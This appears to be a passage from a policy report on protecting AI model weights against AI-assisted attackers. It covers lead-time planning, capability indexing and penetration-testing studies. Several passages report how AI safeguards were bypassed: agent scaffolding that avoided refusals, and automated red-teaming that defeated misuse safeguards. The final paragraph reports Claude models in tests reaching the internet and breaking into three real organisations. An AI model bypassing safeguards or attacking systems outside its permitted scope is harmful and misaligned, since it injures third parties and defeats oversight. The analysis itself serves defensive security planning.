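| Quantity | Encrypted data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | Years the data must stay secret | Time the model remains worth stealing |
| *Y* | Years to replace the encryption | Lead time, from deciding on a protection to having it in working order |
| *Z* | Years until a quantum computer | Time until a given class of attacker can defeat today's protection |

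The formula adds *X* to *Y* because the attacker already has the encrypted data and only needs to wait. But a developer shouldn't simply do the same, because someone who wants a model's weights has to get them out of the company first. If the current defences hold until stronger ones are ready, an attacker who becomes more capable later has no previously stolen weights to exploit. Weights therefore resemble signatures more than medical records, and a developer that keeps producing valuable models is late if *Y* exceeds *Z*.

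A model's useful life limits how long it is exposed. Suppose a new protection takes 30 months to build, criminals will be able to defeat the old one in 12 months, and the model will be worth stealing for 24 months. The model is exposed from month 12 to month 24, and its successors are exposed for another six months, until the protection is ready. The developer is therefore 18 months late. Adding the model's useful life (*X*) to the time needed to build the protection (*Y*), as Mosca's theorem does, would give a delay of 42 months instead.

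The original formula does apply if an attacker records encrypted weights as they travel between data centres, because the attacker could then wait for a quantum computer to decrypt them, as with medical records. Even so, a model that loses its value in two years is a poor target for someone who must wait ten.

*X* is hard to estimate because it depends on what the thief wants. AISI found that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, so a criminal who wants only those skills could wait about half a year and download a model that has them. A state that wants a model able to automate AI research might value it for longer, or might need it only briefly to get ahead. An old model may still help with weapons after it stops selling, so the danger to the public doesn't end then. For planning, the developer can treat the danger as ending when a thief could get the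 same help elsewhere.

The lead time *Y* ranges from weeks for a change in approval rules to around five years, which RAND estimated in 2024 for some of the measures needed against the strongest states. If a developer starts installing RAND's SL3 controls in December 2026 and takes the expected six to 12 months, it would finish 2 to 11 months after open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra arrive, assuming AISI's past lag holds. This is a rough warning, because a syndicate couldn't necessarily defeat SL3 just by having such a model.

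### Starting with the slowest work

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same kind of planning to the highest security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

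Version 0.1, published in March 2026, therefore covers only requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and organisational skills. Most ordinary controls will come in later versions. Like the NSA in 2022, the task force has told organisations where to start before the standard is complete. The draft's acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, though being listed doesn't imply endorsing the whole draft.

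Three kinds of work have to start early:

- **Buildings.** All equipment that can reach protected information must sit in areas built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. These areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and shielding against leaked radio signals. Normally they have no windows. Retrofitting an ordinary data centre to this standard on short notice would be very hard.
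- **Chips.** The processors that run AI models would have to keep weights safe even when an attacker controls the surrounding server or has the chip in hand. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relies on a secure part of the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, so developers have to approach chipmakers while a new design is still on paper.
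- **Network equipment.** Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one flawed product doesn't expose the traffic. Each device needs FIPS 140-3 validation, so slow validation would also affect AI developers.

A developer could take a faster route with chips by allowing only a fixed set of programs on them, after checking that none can leak data alone or in combination. This doesn't depend on the chipmaker but may be more complex for the developer to run.

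This preparation shortens *Y*. If a developer has already built the slow parts, it needs six months of lead time after deciding to act, instead of several years. Six months is still long compared with recent AI progress. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would increase by a factor of about 2.4 between the decision and activation. The developer would therefore have to decide before attackers are ready, on evidence that could turn out to be wrong.

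The target may also be too late for the situation the draft mainly addresses, an AI company close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic has said its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, one or two years before the task force's target.

Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions that could change the design:

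1. Can private companies vet staff well enough, or do they need the government's help?
2. Can anyone reliably detect malicious content in outside data, such as training text designed to plant a hidden weakness in a model?
3. Can developers protect long-distance links against leading states, even with several encryption devices in a row?

The second question is the hardest to fit into a plan about lead times. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review whatever the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers and say that only research breakthroughs can fully solve the problem. Developers can't schedule breakthroughs the way they schedule construction. If the answer to the third question is no, developers could not avoid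 the physical transfers that make it hard to train one model across several sites.

### A national sprint

A standard can specify what companies should start first, but someone has to pay for the work. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on model weights, argues that the market won't, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. He estimates that the United States is still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states.

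Nevo proposes that the White House lead a security sprint over two to three years, involving the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation. It would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared services, such as intelligence about threats to AI companies. On software, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs without changing what they do and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. On hardware, the government would help chipmakers use protections against tampering that it has so far kept to itself, and might stockpile critical components.

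The plan for facilities has three stages:

1. The government studies whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether existing sites could be converted.
2. The defence or energy department supports small pilot sites that can run models but can't do pre-training. These would also serve as emergency shelter for a model that turns out to be critical only after training.
3. The government and industry build full-scale centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them.

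The goal is for the country to have the tools ready without having to use all of them. Nevo argues that this doesn't in itself slow down AI development. This argument is more convincing for the early stages, since a feasibility study costs little and provides some information whatever happens. Full-scale centres would tie up money and specialists, and a building designed around today's chips might be out of date by the time the country needed it.

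The encryption migration also has a source of pressure that the sprint lacks. The executive order uses the government's purchasing power by setting rules for contractors, and the NSA can refuse products that don't comply. A similar purchasing rule for weight security would cover only AI developers that sell to the government, and Nevo leaves open whether the government should require companies to adopt the tools, reward them for it or leave it voluntary.

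### Where the comparison breaks down

Cryptographers don't know when a quantum computer will arrive that can break public-key methods at the key sizes in use, but they know that is the capability to prepare for. AI has no comparable dividing line, since an attacker's chance of success might rise from 5 percent to 15 and then 30 over several models, at a different pace for each attack vector. A developer would have to choose a threshold, such as the 20 percent in RAND's rule for assigning defences, and estimate when each vector's success rate will cross it. Most of the evidence for such estimates comes from simulated networks that nobody was defending.

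The second difference is that encryption has a known replacement. NIST spent about 10 years testing candidates in public, and the three resulting standards can replace the old algorithms almost everywhere. Nothing similar exists for model weights, because each protection stops only some attacks. Vetting staff, for example, can reduce the risk of a bribed employee but doesn't fix a flaw in a server. A government can require post-quantum key establishment by 2030 and check whether a system has it, but verifying that a system is secure against criminals with AI agents is much harder.

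AI also helps defenders, whereas a quantum computer does nothing to repair the encryption it breaks. Developers can use their best models to find flaws in their own code before criminals get comparable ones. Nevo expects defenders to benefit more slowly, because they need to evaluate new tools, get them approved and install them on critical systems, while attackers can use them immediately. If he is wrong, some expensive protections might never become necessary. Planning for stronger attackers is therefore a riskier investment than post-quantum migration, where the old algorithms will have to be replaced if anyone builds a quantum computer that can break them.

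Organisations can also repair their defences faster after many ordinary attacks than after their encryption is broken. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that a company can remove malware, patch a flaw or dismiss a corrupt employee once it finds them, whereas replacing broken encryption generally takes years. This is a reason to prepare less for AI-assisted hackers than for quantum computers, but a developer that patches a flaw the day after its weights are stolen still can't get them back. A few of its defences, such as chips and shielded buildings, also take as long to replace as encryption does.

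American policy in June 2026 reflected these differences. According to an article in The National Law Review, that month's orders on AI and quantum computing both responded to the concern that new technology can make attacks easier and shorten the time available to respond. The article describes the most notable part of the June 2 AI order as a provision giving the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners. Officials could use that access to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. The quantum order instead sets a deadline for putting the defences in place.

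## Can required protections be tied to measured capability growth?

A rule for model weights could combine what the two June 2026 orders do separately: measure what AI lets attackers do, and use the result to decide which protections developers need and by when. Under this approach, called capability indexing, required protections rise when a stated measure of attacker or AI capability rises. Several groups have proposed parts of such a rule for model weights, but nobody appears to have published a complete one.

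### Proposals and objections

The closest existing approach is the if-then commitment behind policies like Anthropic's, an idea METR helped develop in early 2023. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, argues that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can accept the same rule, because it imposes no burden if dangerous capabilities never arrive. He has also seen companies hire more security staff once their leaders realised that weak security could delay the next model.

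If-then commitments rely on measuring the developer's own model to judge how much harm a thief could do with it. An index would measure the tools available to thieves, so a company might have to improve its security even if its own models did not become more capable.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for some of what a rule tying protections to capability growth would need, including standards with measurable security baselines and frameworks that connect AI capabilities to cybersecurity outcomes. It draws on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Three of the team work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from more testing. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the recommendations.

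The Frontier Model Forum counts "security measures proportional to the sophistication of potential threat actors and model capabilities" among the critical needs, though mainly in the context of preventing misuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* more specifically proposes that companies protect their riskier internal models against at least OC4 and keep updating their plans as threats change.

The US government has come closest to an official measurement. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government early access. The order supplies a measure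 and a threshold, but it doesn't require any level of weight security for covered models, and it rules out using this process to create compulsory licensing. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes national security and anti-regulation factions within the administration, and the anti-regulation faction would probably resist adding a security requirement.

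Google DeepMind has argued against raising security as models get better at hacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's case for applying only SL2 to models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want such models, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This argument is about what a thief could do with the stolen model, so it doesn't settle whether SL2 would still keep out the same thieves once they had similar models of their own.

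Murray and colleagues also criticise if-then rules for measuring capability rather than risk. They argue that this leaves no way to tell how much a required safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. An index would have the same weakness unless someone linked its readings to attackers' chances of success.

### What to measure, and who does it

An index could follow the best closed models, the best open-weight models or the attacks that criminals actually carry out.

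| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | Gives early warning of what others will have later | Overstates what most criminals can use today, because of safeguards |
| Best open-weight model | Shows what anyone can run without monitoring | Leaves out secret tools and stolen access to closed models |
| Observed attacks | Includes real defenders and real criminals | Arrives late, and many attacks stay hidden |

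The number of weight thefts would be a poor index for setting required protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. By that count, thefts would have stayed at zero while AI's hacking skills grew quickly. Waiting for thefts would also defeat the purpose of setting thresholds before harm happens at scale, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats as urgent.

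Other observations show changes in attackers' capabilities sooner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. That figure is directly relevant to patch deadlines, but it doesn't measure the threat from bribery or break-ins.

The best open-weight model is probably the most useful measure of the AI capability available to criminals, with closed models as a warning of what comes next. Open-weight models can also be tested without a company's permission, because anyone can download them. By contrast, according to Lawfare, it is doubtful that a US president could force developers to submit unreleased models for review, although the leading companies already let CAISI test theirs voluntarily.

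A public body such as AISI could publish the readings and keep the test tasks secret, so that developers can't train on them. The American benchmark is less suitable because its assessments are classified. The order allows agencies to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an auditor or a customer couldn't check the reading on which a requirement was based.

The body would also need to test often. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median time between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At that pace, testing once a year would miss about seven releases.

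### From a reading to a requirement

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI, recommends using a model's capability level as a proxy for its risk and suggests a scale like AISI's Cyber Capability Levels. These levels grade tasks by the expertise they require, from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors. A standards body could link the levels to RAND's classes. For example, if an open-weight model reliably completed practitioner-level tasks, the body might assume that an amateur now has a practitioner's skill.

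This assumption should apply only to the attack vectors that the tests cover. A better hacking score is a reason to raise a lone professional's rating for attacks on neglected login systems, but not for bribery. RAND's assignment rule would then determine whether the matching defence moved to a lower tier.

Someone still has to estimate how a test score changes an attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues have shown how experts could do this, and they suggest that regulators might eventually set thresholds in terms of expected harm. But their experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so such estimates are least reliable for the most advanced skills.

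A presumption like FedRAMP's would avoid treating capability measurements as more precise than they are. Once a measured AI capability passed a threshold, developers would have to assume that attackers had that capability unless they could show otherwise.

### Aim at the attacker on the day the protection is ready

Today's requirement should depend on the attacker a developer expects when the new protection starts working. Otherwise a protection that takes a year to build would be a year out of date on its first day. This is the same comparison of lead time with attackers' progress that applies to post-quantum signatures, turned into a calculation. If a measure doubles every *D* months and a protection takes *L* months to build, then

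*growth during the lead time = 2^(L/D)*

AISI's earlier and later estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and 4.7 months, give very different results:

| Lead time | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | New approval rules | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | Fastest installation of RAND's SL3 controls | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
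| 12 months | Slowest installation of RAND's SL3 controls | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 60 months | Slowest measures against the strongest states | About 7,000 times | About 180 times |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a more recent UK assessment that capabilities double at least every four months, which would mean at least eightfold growth in a year.

Suppose a standards body wants hardware limits on outgoing data in place by the time open-weight models can do 20-hour hacking tasks, and the limits take 12 months to install. If the length of task the models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow 5.9-fold during installation, so developers should start when the models reach 3.4 hours. If it doubles every 8 months, they can wait until 7.1 hours. A body that assumed 8 months when the truth was 4.7 would get its protection about five months late. One that assumed 4.7 when the truth was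 8 would get it about eight months early. The 20-hour threshold is invented, but the example shows that the body has to decide whether it would rather risk being late or early.

The lag between closed and open-weight models shortens the forecast. If open-weight models continue to trail by 4 to 7 months, today's best closed models show roughly what criminals will be able to download 4 to 7 months from now. With a 12-month lead time, the body would have to extrapolate only the remaining five to eight months. At the faster rate, that means growth of 2.1 to 3.3 times, instead of 5.9 times over the full 12 months.

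Over five years, the two doubling times give answers that differ by a factor of almost 40, so the formula is useless for planning new data centres and chips. A developer has to decide whether it may need them and, if so, start building them before any index can show they are needed.

### Why task length is not attacker strength

The formula projects a score on a test, not the attacker's strength. RAND's standard state operation (OC4) has 100 people, ten times as many as a criminal syndicate. If task length measured labour, a tenfold increase would take about 16 months at the faster rate, and the syndicate would then match the state operation.

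That calculation is flawed because a model that can finish a 20-hour task doesn't necessarily succeed at attacks ten times as often as one that can finish a two-hour task. It might succeed no more often if the main obstacle is a guard or an alert security team, or far more often if it can now complete the one step that used to stop it. Probabilities also can't exceed 100 percent, so an attack that works 30 percent of the time can't become 5.9 times as likely to succeed.

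AISI's measure also covers only one attempt at one task on an undefended target. An attacker can run many agents at once, which adds labour without lengthening the tasks each agent can do. The 5.9-fold figure is therefore best for judging how out of date an assumption about attackers may become during a year of construction. It can't be used to multiply an attacker's headcount, budget or chance of success.

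### Time to comply, and whether levels can fall

The deadline for a protection should match the time it takes to put in place. If a rule allowed six months for work that takes 12, even careful developers would break it, and regulators would probably stop enforcing it. Small companies would have the most trouble. Painter describes a worry he heard that startups with about 30 employees might have to stop all research and put everyone to work on security. Cheaper, ready-made protections would help them more than a longer deadline, because attackers would keep improving during the extra time.

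Required protection levels could fall as well as rise, but attackers rarely lose abilities. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a measure of attacker capability based on such models would almost never go down. Requirements could still ease for other reasons, such as a stolen model becoming less useful or defences improving.

Redwood Research's essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* discusses the second possibility, pointing out that developers of powerful AI will be able to use that AI to protect their weights. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between attack and defence, likewise holds that the advantage is measurable and not predetermined.

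An index that measured only attack would miss improvements in defense. A developer could use AI similar to what attackers have to attack its own systems, and the standards body could relax a requirement if the attacks kept failing. The body should require several good results first, because one successful theft would do far more harm than a few months of unnecessary precautions. Lower security levels would save little on finished buildings and would mostly reduce day-to-day burdens, such as two-person approval and slow access to the weights.

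### Precedents

Cryptographic key lengths are the clearest example of requirements that follow attackers' progress. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months, a key would need one more bit every 18 months, or 20 more over 30 years, to stay equally hard to guess. Standards bodies can therefore choose key lengths based on how long the data will need protection, not just on what is secure when it is encrypted. NIST's plan to deprecate weaker versions of today's public-key methods after 2030 gives users similar advance notice.

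Model security has no equivalent of adding one bit to an encryption key. Nobody knows how many layers of software or how much staff vetting would offset one doubling of AI's hacking skill. An index can also miss a new method of attack. Longer keys work well against gradually faster computers, but a quantum computer would break the same public-key methods without guessing every key.

CISA's patching directive ties requirements to what attackers can do now by shortening the deadline for fixing a flaw once attackers exploit it. This works without a forecast because agencies can install a patch in days. The same design would fail for a shielded building, which would take years to finish after the need became clear.

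The EU Code's exemption for models that an open-weight rival has surpassed works like an automatic index, but one that runs only downward.

### How an index could fail

Models can reach the maximum score on a test. METR once designed AI research tasks to take human experts eight hours, and Painter reported in 2025 that models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected even tests that hard to stop being informative soon. AISI has since had the same problem with its longest hacking tasks. An index based on such tests would stay flat however fast models were improving. To prevent this, the rule could treat a perfect score as proof that models have passed the threshold, and keep the higher requirement until someone builds a harder test. Painter suggests basing some triggers on other evidence, such as incident reports or how people use the models.

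Results also depend on test conditions, such as AISI's limit on tokens. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers give models different tools and prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. The answers may have been in some models' training data.

RAND's own research shows how much depends on the choice of test. It first studied people using AI on hacking tasks and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled and almost never completed the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with humans. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Newer models explain part of the difference, but the first study also measured how much an assistant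 helps struggling beginners, while the second measured what an agent can do alone. Tying security requirements to the first study's results might have left every requirement unchanged.

Attackers' secret abilities are harder to account for. States don't publish their best tools, and R&D World reports that since April 2026 some developers have kept their strongest hacking models for vetted partners. Public tests therefore give only a lower bound on what the strongest attackers can do, so the index is more useful for assessing amateurs and criminals than states. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which could fill some of the gap at SL4 and SL5.

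A developer that measures its own model has a reason to get a low score, since a high one brings expensive obligations. *Safety standards*, a proposal for regulating AI, suggests that an international agency could fine a developer if a deployed model later turns out to have a capability that should have triggered safety checks, which would give developers a reason to test thoroughly or take precautions anyway. The temptation to get low scores would be smaller if a public body tested open-weight models, although companies could still lobby over the choice of test. Firms that sell security assessments have a reason to want high scores, which would bring them more work.

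Finally, an index could require a level that nobody can reach yet, such as SL5. Developers might not know whether they had met it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that RAND's list of SL5 measures may include more than is needed or may not be enough.

The rule therefore needs a fallback. A developer could halt work on the model, keep fewer copies at fewer sites, or put the model on an isolated network and accept slower research. According to Painter, early versions of the if-then commitment also let a company continue if it thought the risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. The company would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention and be open with its staff and the public. Painter thought companies still needed to spell out what these duties meant in practice. Without that detail, this exception would let a developer ignore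 the index whenever a rival did.

### Simpler rules

Four simpler rules would avoid some of these problems, mostly by requiring less measurement:

| Rule | How it keeps up with attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Experts reconsider the requirements on schedule | They may leave everything unchanged |
| Expiry clauses | A list of controls lapses unless someone renews it | Renewal can become automatic, or a late revision can leave no valid list |
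| A margin of one level | Developers prepare for a stronger attacker than they expect | Expensive, and nobody knows how long the margin lasts |
| Goals without control lists | The promised outcome stays the same while the controls change | Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has met the goal |

Review dates are the easiest to adopt, and several policies already have them. But a date alone doesn't ensure that reviewers consider attackers, as Anthropic's 2026 revisions show. Reviews would be more useful if reviewers had to publish the latest capability measurement for open-weight models and explain any decision to leave the attacker ratings unchanged.

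Expiry clauses put more pressure on the people who write standards, because requirements lapse if they do nothing. These clauses suit the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly, such as patch deadlines and attacker ratings. An expiry date on a whole catalogue of controls would be dangerous if revising it took as long as the last full revision of SP 800-53.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* in effect proposes protecting riskier internal models with one extra security level. This margin doesn't depend on a test that could reach its ceiling or on a forecast of the doubling time. It also protects against attackers' secret abilities, at least until attackers move up more than one class. But the developer would have to pay for all of SL4's protections.

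Google DeepMind already sets security goals without listing the controls needed to meet them, and RAND calls its 2026 levels for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A developer could keep its old controls and claim that they still meet the goal. An outsider would need to test the defences against a realistic attacker to check that claim.

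## Do security tests reflect attackers who use current AI tools?

A security test shows whether one team, with certain skills, time and tools, got past a developer's defences on a certain date. If the team fails, the developer has some evidence that similar teams would fail too, but much less evidence about attackers who work longer, know more or have better tools. A developer that has held off testers working by hand therefore can't assume it would hold off a criminal group with AI agents.

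Even a realistic test proves little if it is run only once, since an attacker with a 50 percent chance of success would fail it half the time. If an attack has a 20 percent chance of success, the most that RAND's lowest feasibility score allows, and attempts are independent, then 13 attempts would all fail 5.5 percent of the time (0.8¹³) and 14 would all fail 4.4 percent of the time. A developer would therefore need 14 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the attacker's chance is below 20 percent. Few companies would hire 14 teams of people to run the same test, but they could run AI agents 14 times.

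### Whom the testers have to imitate

RAND advises AI developers to bring in outside red teams that simulate "relevant threat actors", and Anthropic's ASL-3 criteria call for periodic tests by expert red teams. Neither specifies the tools the red teams should use, so a team could satisfy either one without using any AI.

Financial regulators specify more of the process. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) describes its TIBER-EU framework as a way to run tailored red-team tests, based on threat intelligence, against the critical systems that a bank uses every day. It published the framework in 2018 and updated it in January 2025. The ECB says one aim is to help firms meet the testing requirements of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation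 guide under DORA*, 2025).

Britain's older scheme, CBEST, also tests live systems. An unofficial comparison on doratlpt.pages.dev reports that CBEST requires accredited outside testers, while DORA lets some firms use their own staff in two tests out of three but bars significant banks from doing so. CBEST and DORA require an outside supplier of threat intelligence, and TIBER-EU at least builds its tests around such intelligence. DORA also requires the testers and defenders to go through the attacks together afterwards, which would show a bank's security staff what an AI-assisted intrusion looks like in their own logs.

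Tests under these schemes can include AI tools even if the schemes don't name them. If threat intelligence shows that criminals use AI-driven tools such as ARTEX, the testers should use something similar. A standard for model weights could adopt this step to update the imitated attacker without a new edition. But threat intelligence mostly describes past attacks, and three years is a long gap between tests. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time.

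### AI agents against professionals

The best comparison of AI agents and human testers on a live network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave every tester an ordinary student's account on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals were paid $2,000 each and spent up to 10 hours looking for weaknesses. Several AI systems did the same job, including ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns tasks to other agents that work in parallel, then passes their findings to a checking module.

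Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. Testers lost some points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 5 |
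| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent (a simpler research agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 0 |

The better ARTEMIS version came second to a professional who had done a lot of scouting before the official start.

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, a rate that matches an average US salary. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and outscored half of the professionals, but the version that outscored nine of them cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. The full 16-hour runs cost $291 for the first version and $944 for the second, and the researchers scored only the first 10 hours of each.

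ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would not make. When its logins failed, the server sent it back to the login page with a code that normally means success, and ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported two minor flaws in the same page and moved on.

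Working through text commands helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. The professionals gave up on an old server because modern browsers would not load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in by setting a command-line tool to ignore the outdated encryption. None of the professionals found that weakness, so a human team would have reported the server as clean. This is the strongest reason in the study for using people and agents together.

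Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13. Most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. A developer that hires a single tester for a day or two should therefore expect to miss most of the flaws, with or without AI.

Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one with at least one kind of hint. They conclude that it could carry out the attacks but often failed to notice where to look. Better models could overcome that weakness without learning new attack techniques.

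The study's main limitation is that the network was easy to break into. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator or system-level access, so the study can't show whether agents would get into a network that keeps professionals out. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

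### Tests in 2026

No later study has repeated the comparison on a live network with a similar sample. Competitions offer more data, but on simpler problems. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams at a 2025 event solved 19 of 20 challenges, while 12 percent of human teams solved all 20. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI worked through 54 such challenges for $109 in computing, compared with $17,218 for equivalent human labour, and that it matched or beat people on speed but not on strategic reasoning. Competition puzzles have planted answers and no defenders, so the price gap probably overstates the saving on a real network.

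The closest case to a test of an AI developer came in October 2026, when the startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems through the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral's staff tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

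Cathedral's staff failed and its agents succeeded, but they attacked different targets. The staff attacked software that Anthropic protects directly. The agents got in through outside companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration, as РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports. The staff might have succeeded by that route too. Cathedral also does cyber work for the US military and government, so its success doesn't show that an amateur could do the same.

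Governments have begun using AI to test their own systems. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Finding a flaw is easier, however, than using it to steal something. Private companies can buy similar tests, such as Amazon's autonomous penetration-testing service, which launched commercially in March 2026 according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

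### Who can test with the strongest models

Developers train released models to refuse advanced hacking requests, and these refusals affect legitimate testers as well as criminals. In the ARTEMIS study, Anthropic's Claude Code and a specialised hacking system called MAPTA both refused the task. The ARTEMIS system used the same underlying models but met no refusals, because its instructions and structure differed. Two testers using the same model can therefore get very different results.

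Anthropic's automated testing suggests that these safeguards can be bypassed. In October 2026 the company compared Anvil, its automated red-teaming system, with people who had looked for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anvil did better in 23 of 24 comparisons within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). Anthropic described Anvil in more detail in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that bounty hunters in one programme had spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. Anvil also got past the cyber safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each.

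Anthropic ran this comparison on its own products. It tested whether a model's misuse safeguards hold, not whether anyone could break into the company's network. Anthropic also separates the two in its bounty for infrastructure and code, which excludes jailbreaks. The result matters for network tests mainly because a criminal with a comparable tool might get hacking help from a closed model that is supposed to refuse.

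A legitimate tester should not have to rely on a jailbreak, so developers offer vetted access with fewer safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
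| Red Team | The above, plus authorised penetration testing | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing of safety-critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

The programme leaves out freelance penetration testers, who can't join the Red Team tier as individuals, and newcomers who have not yet reported any flaws. European testers of payment systems may be wary of a tier that needs the US government's approval. Smaller AI developers would have to ask a competitor for the best tools to test their own networks.

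Criminals don't need vetted access, because they can use models with few guardrails, as the ARTEX attacks showed. Testers without vetted access can use the same models, and for some purposes they should. Developers that guard valuable model weights need one test with the best open-weight model and another with the best closed model with its safeguards turned off, because attackers also steal access to closed models.

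### When a test reaches real organisations

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards also risk it attacking something outside the test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a zero-day in the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic then reviewed its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests run with an outside company and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

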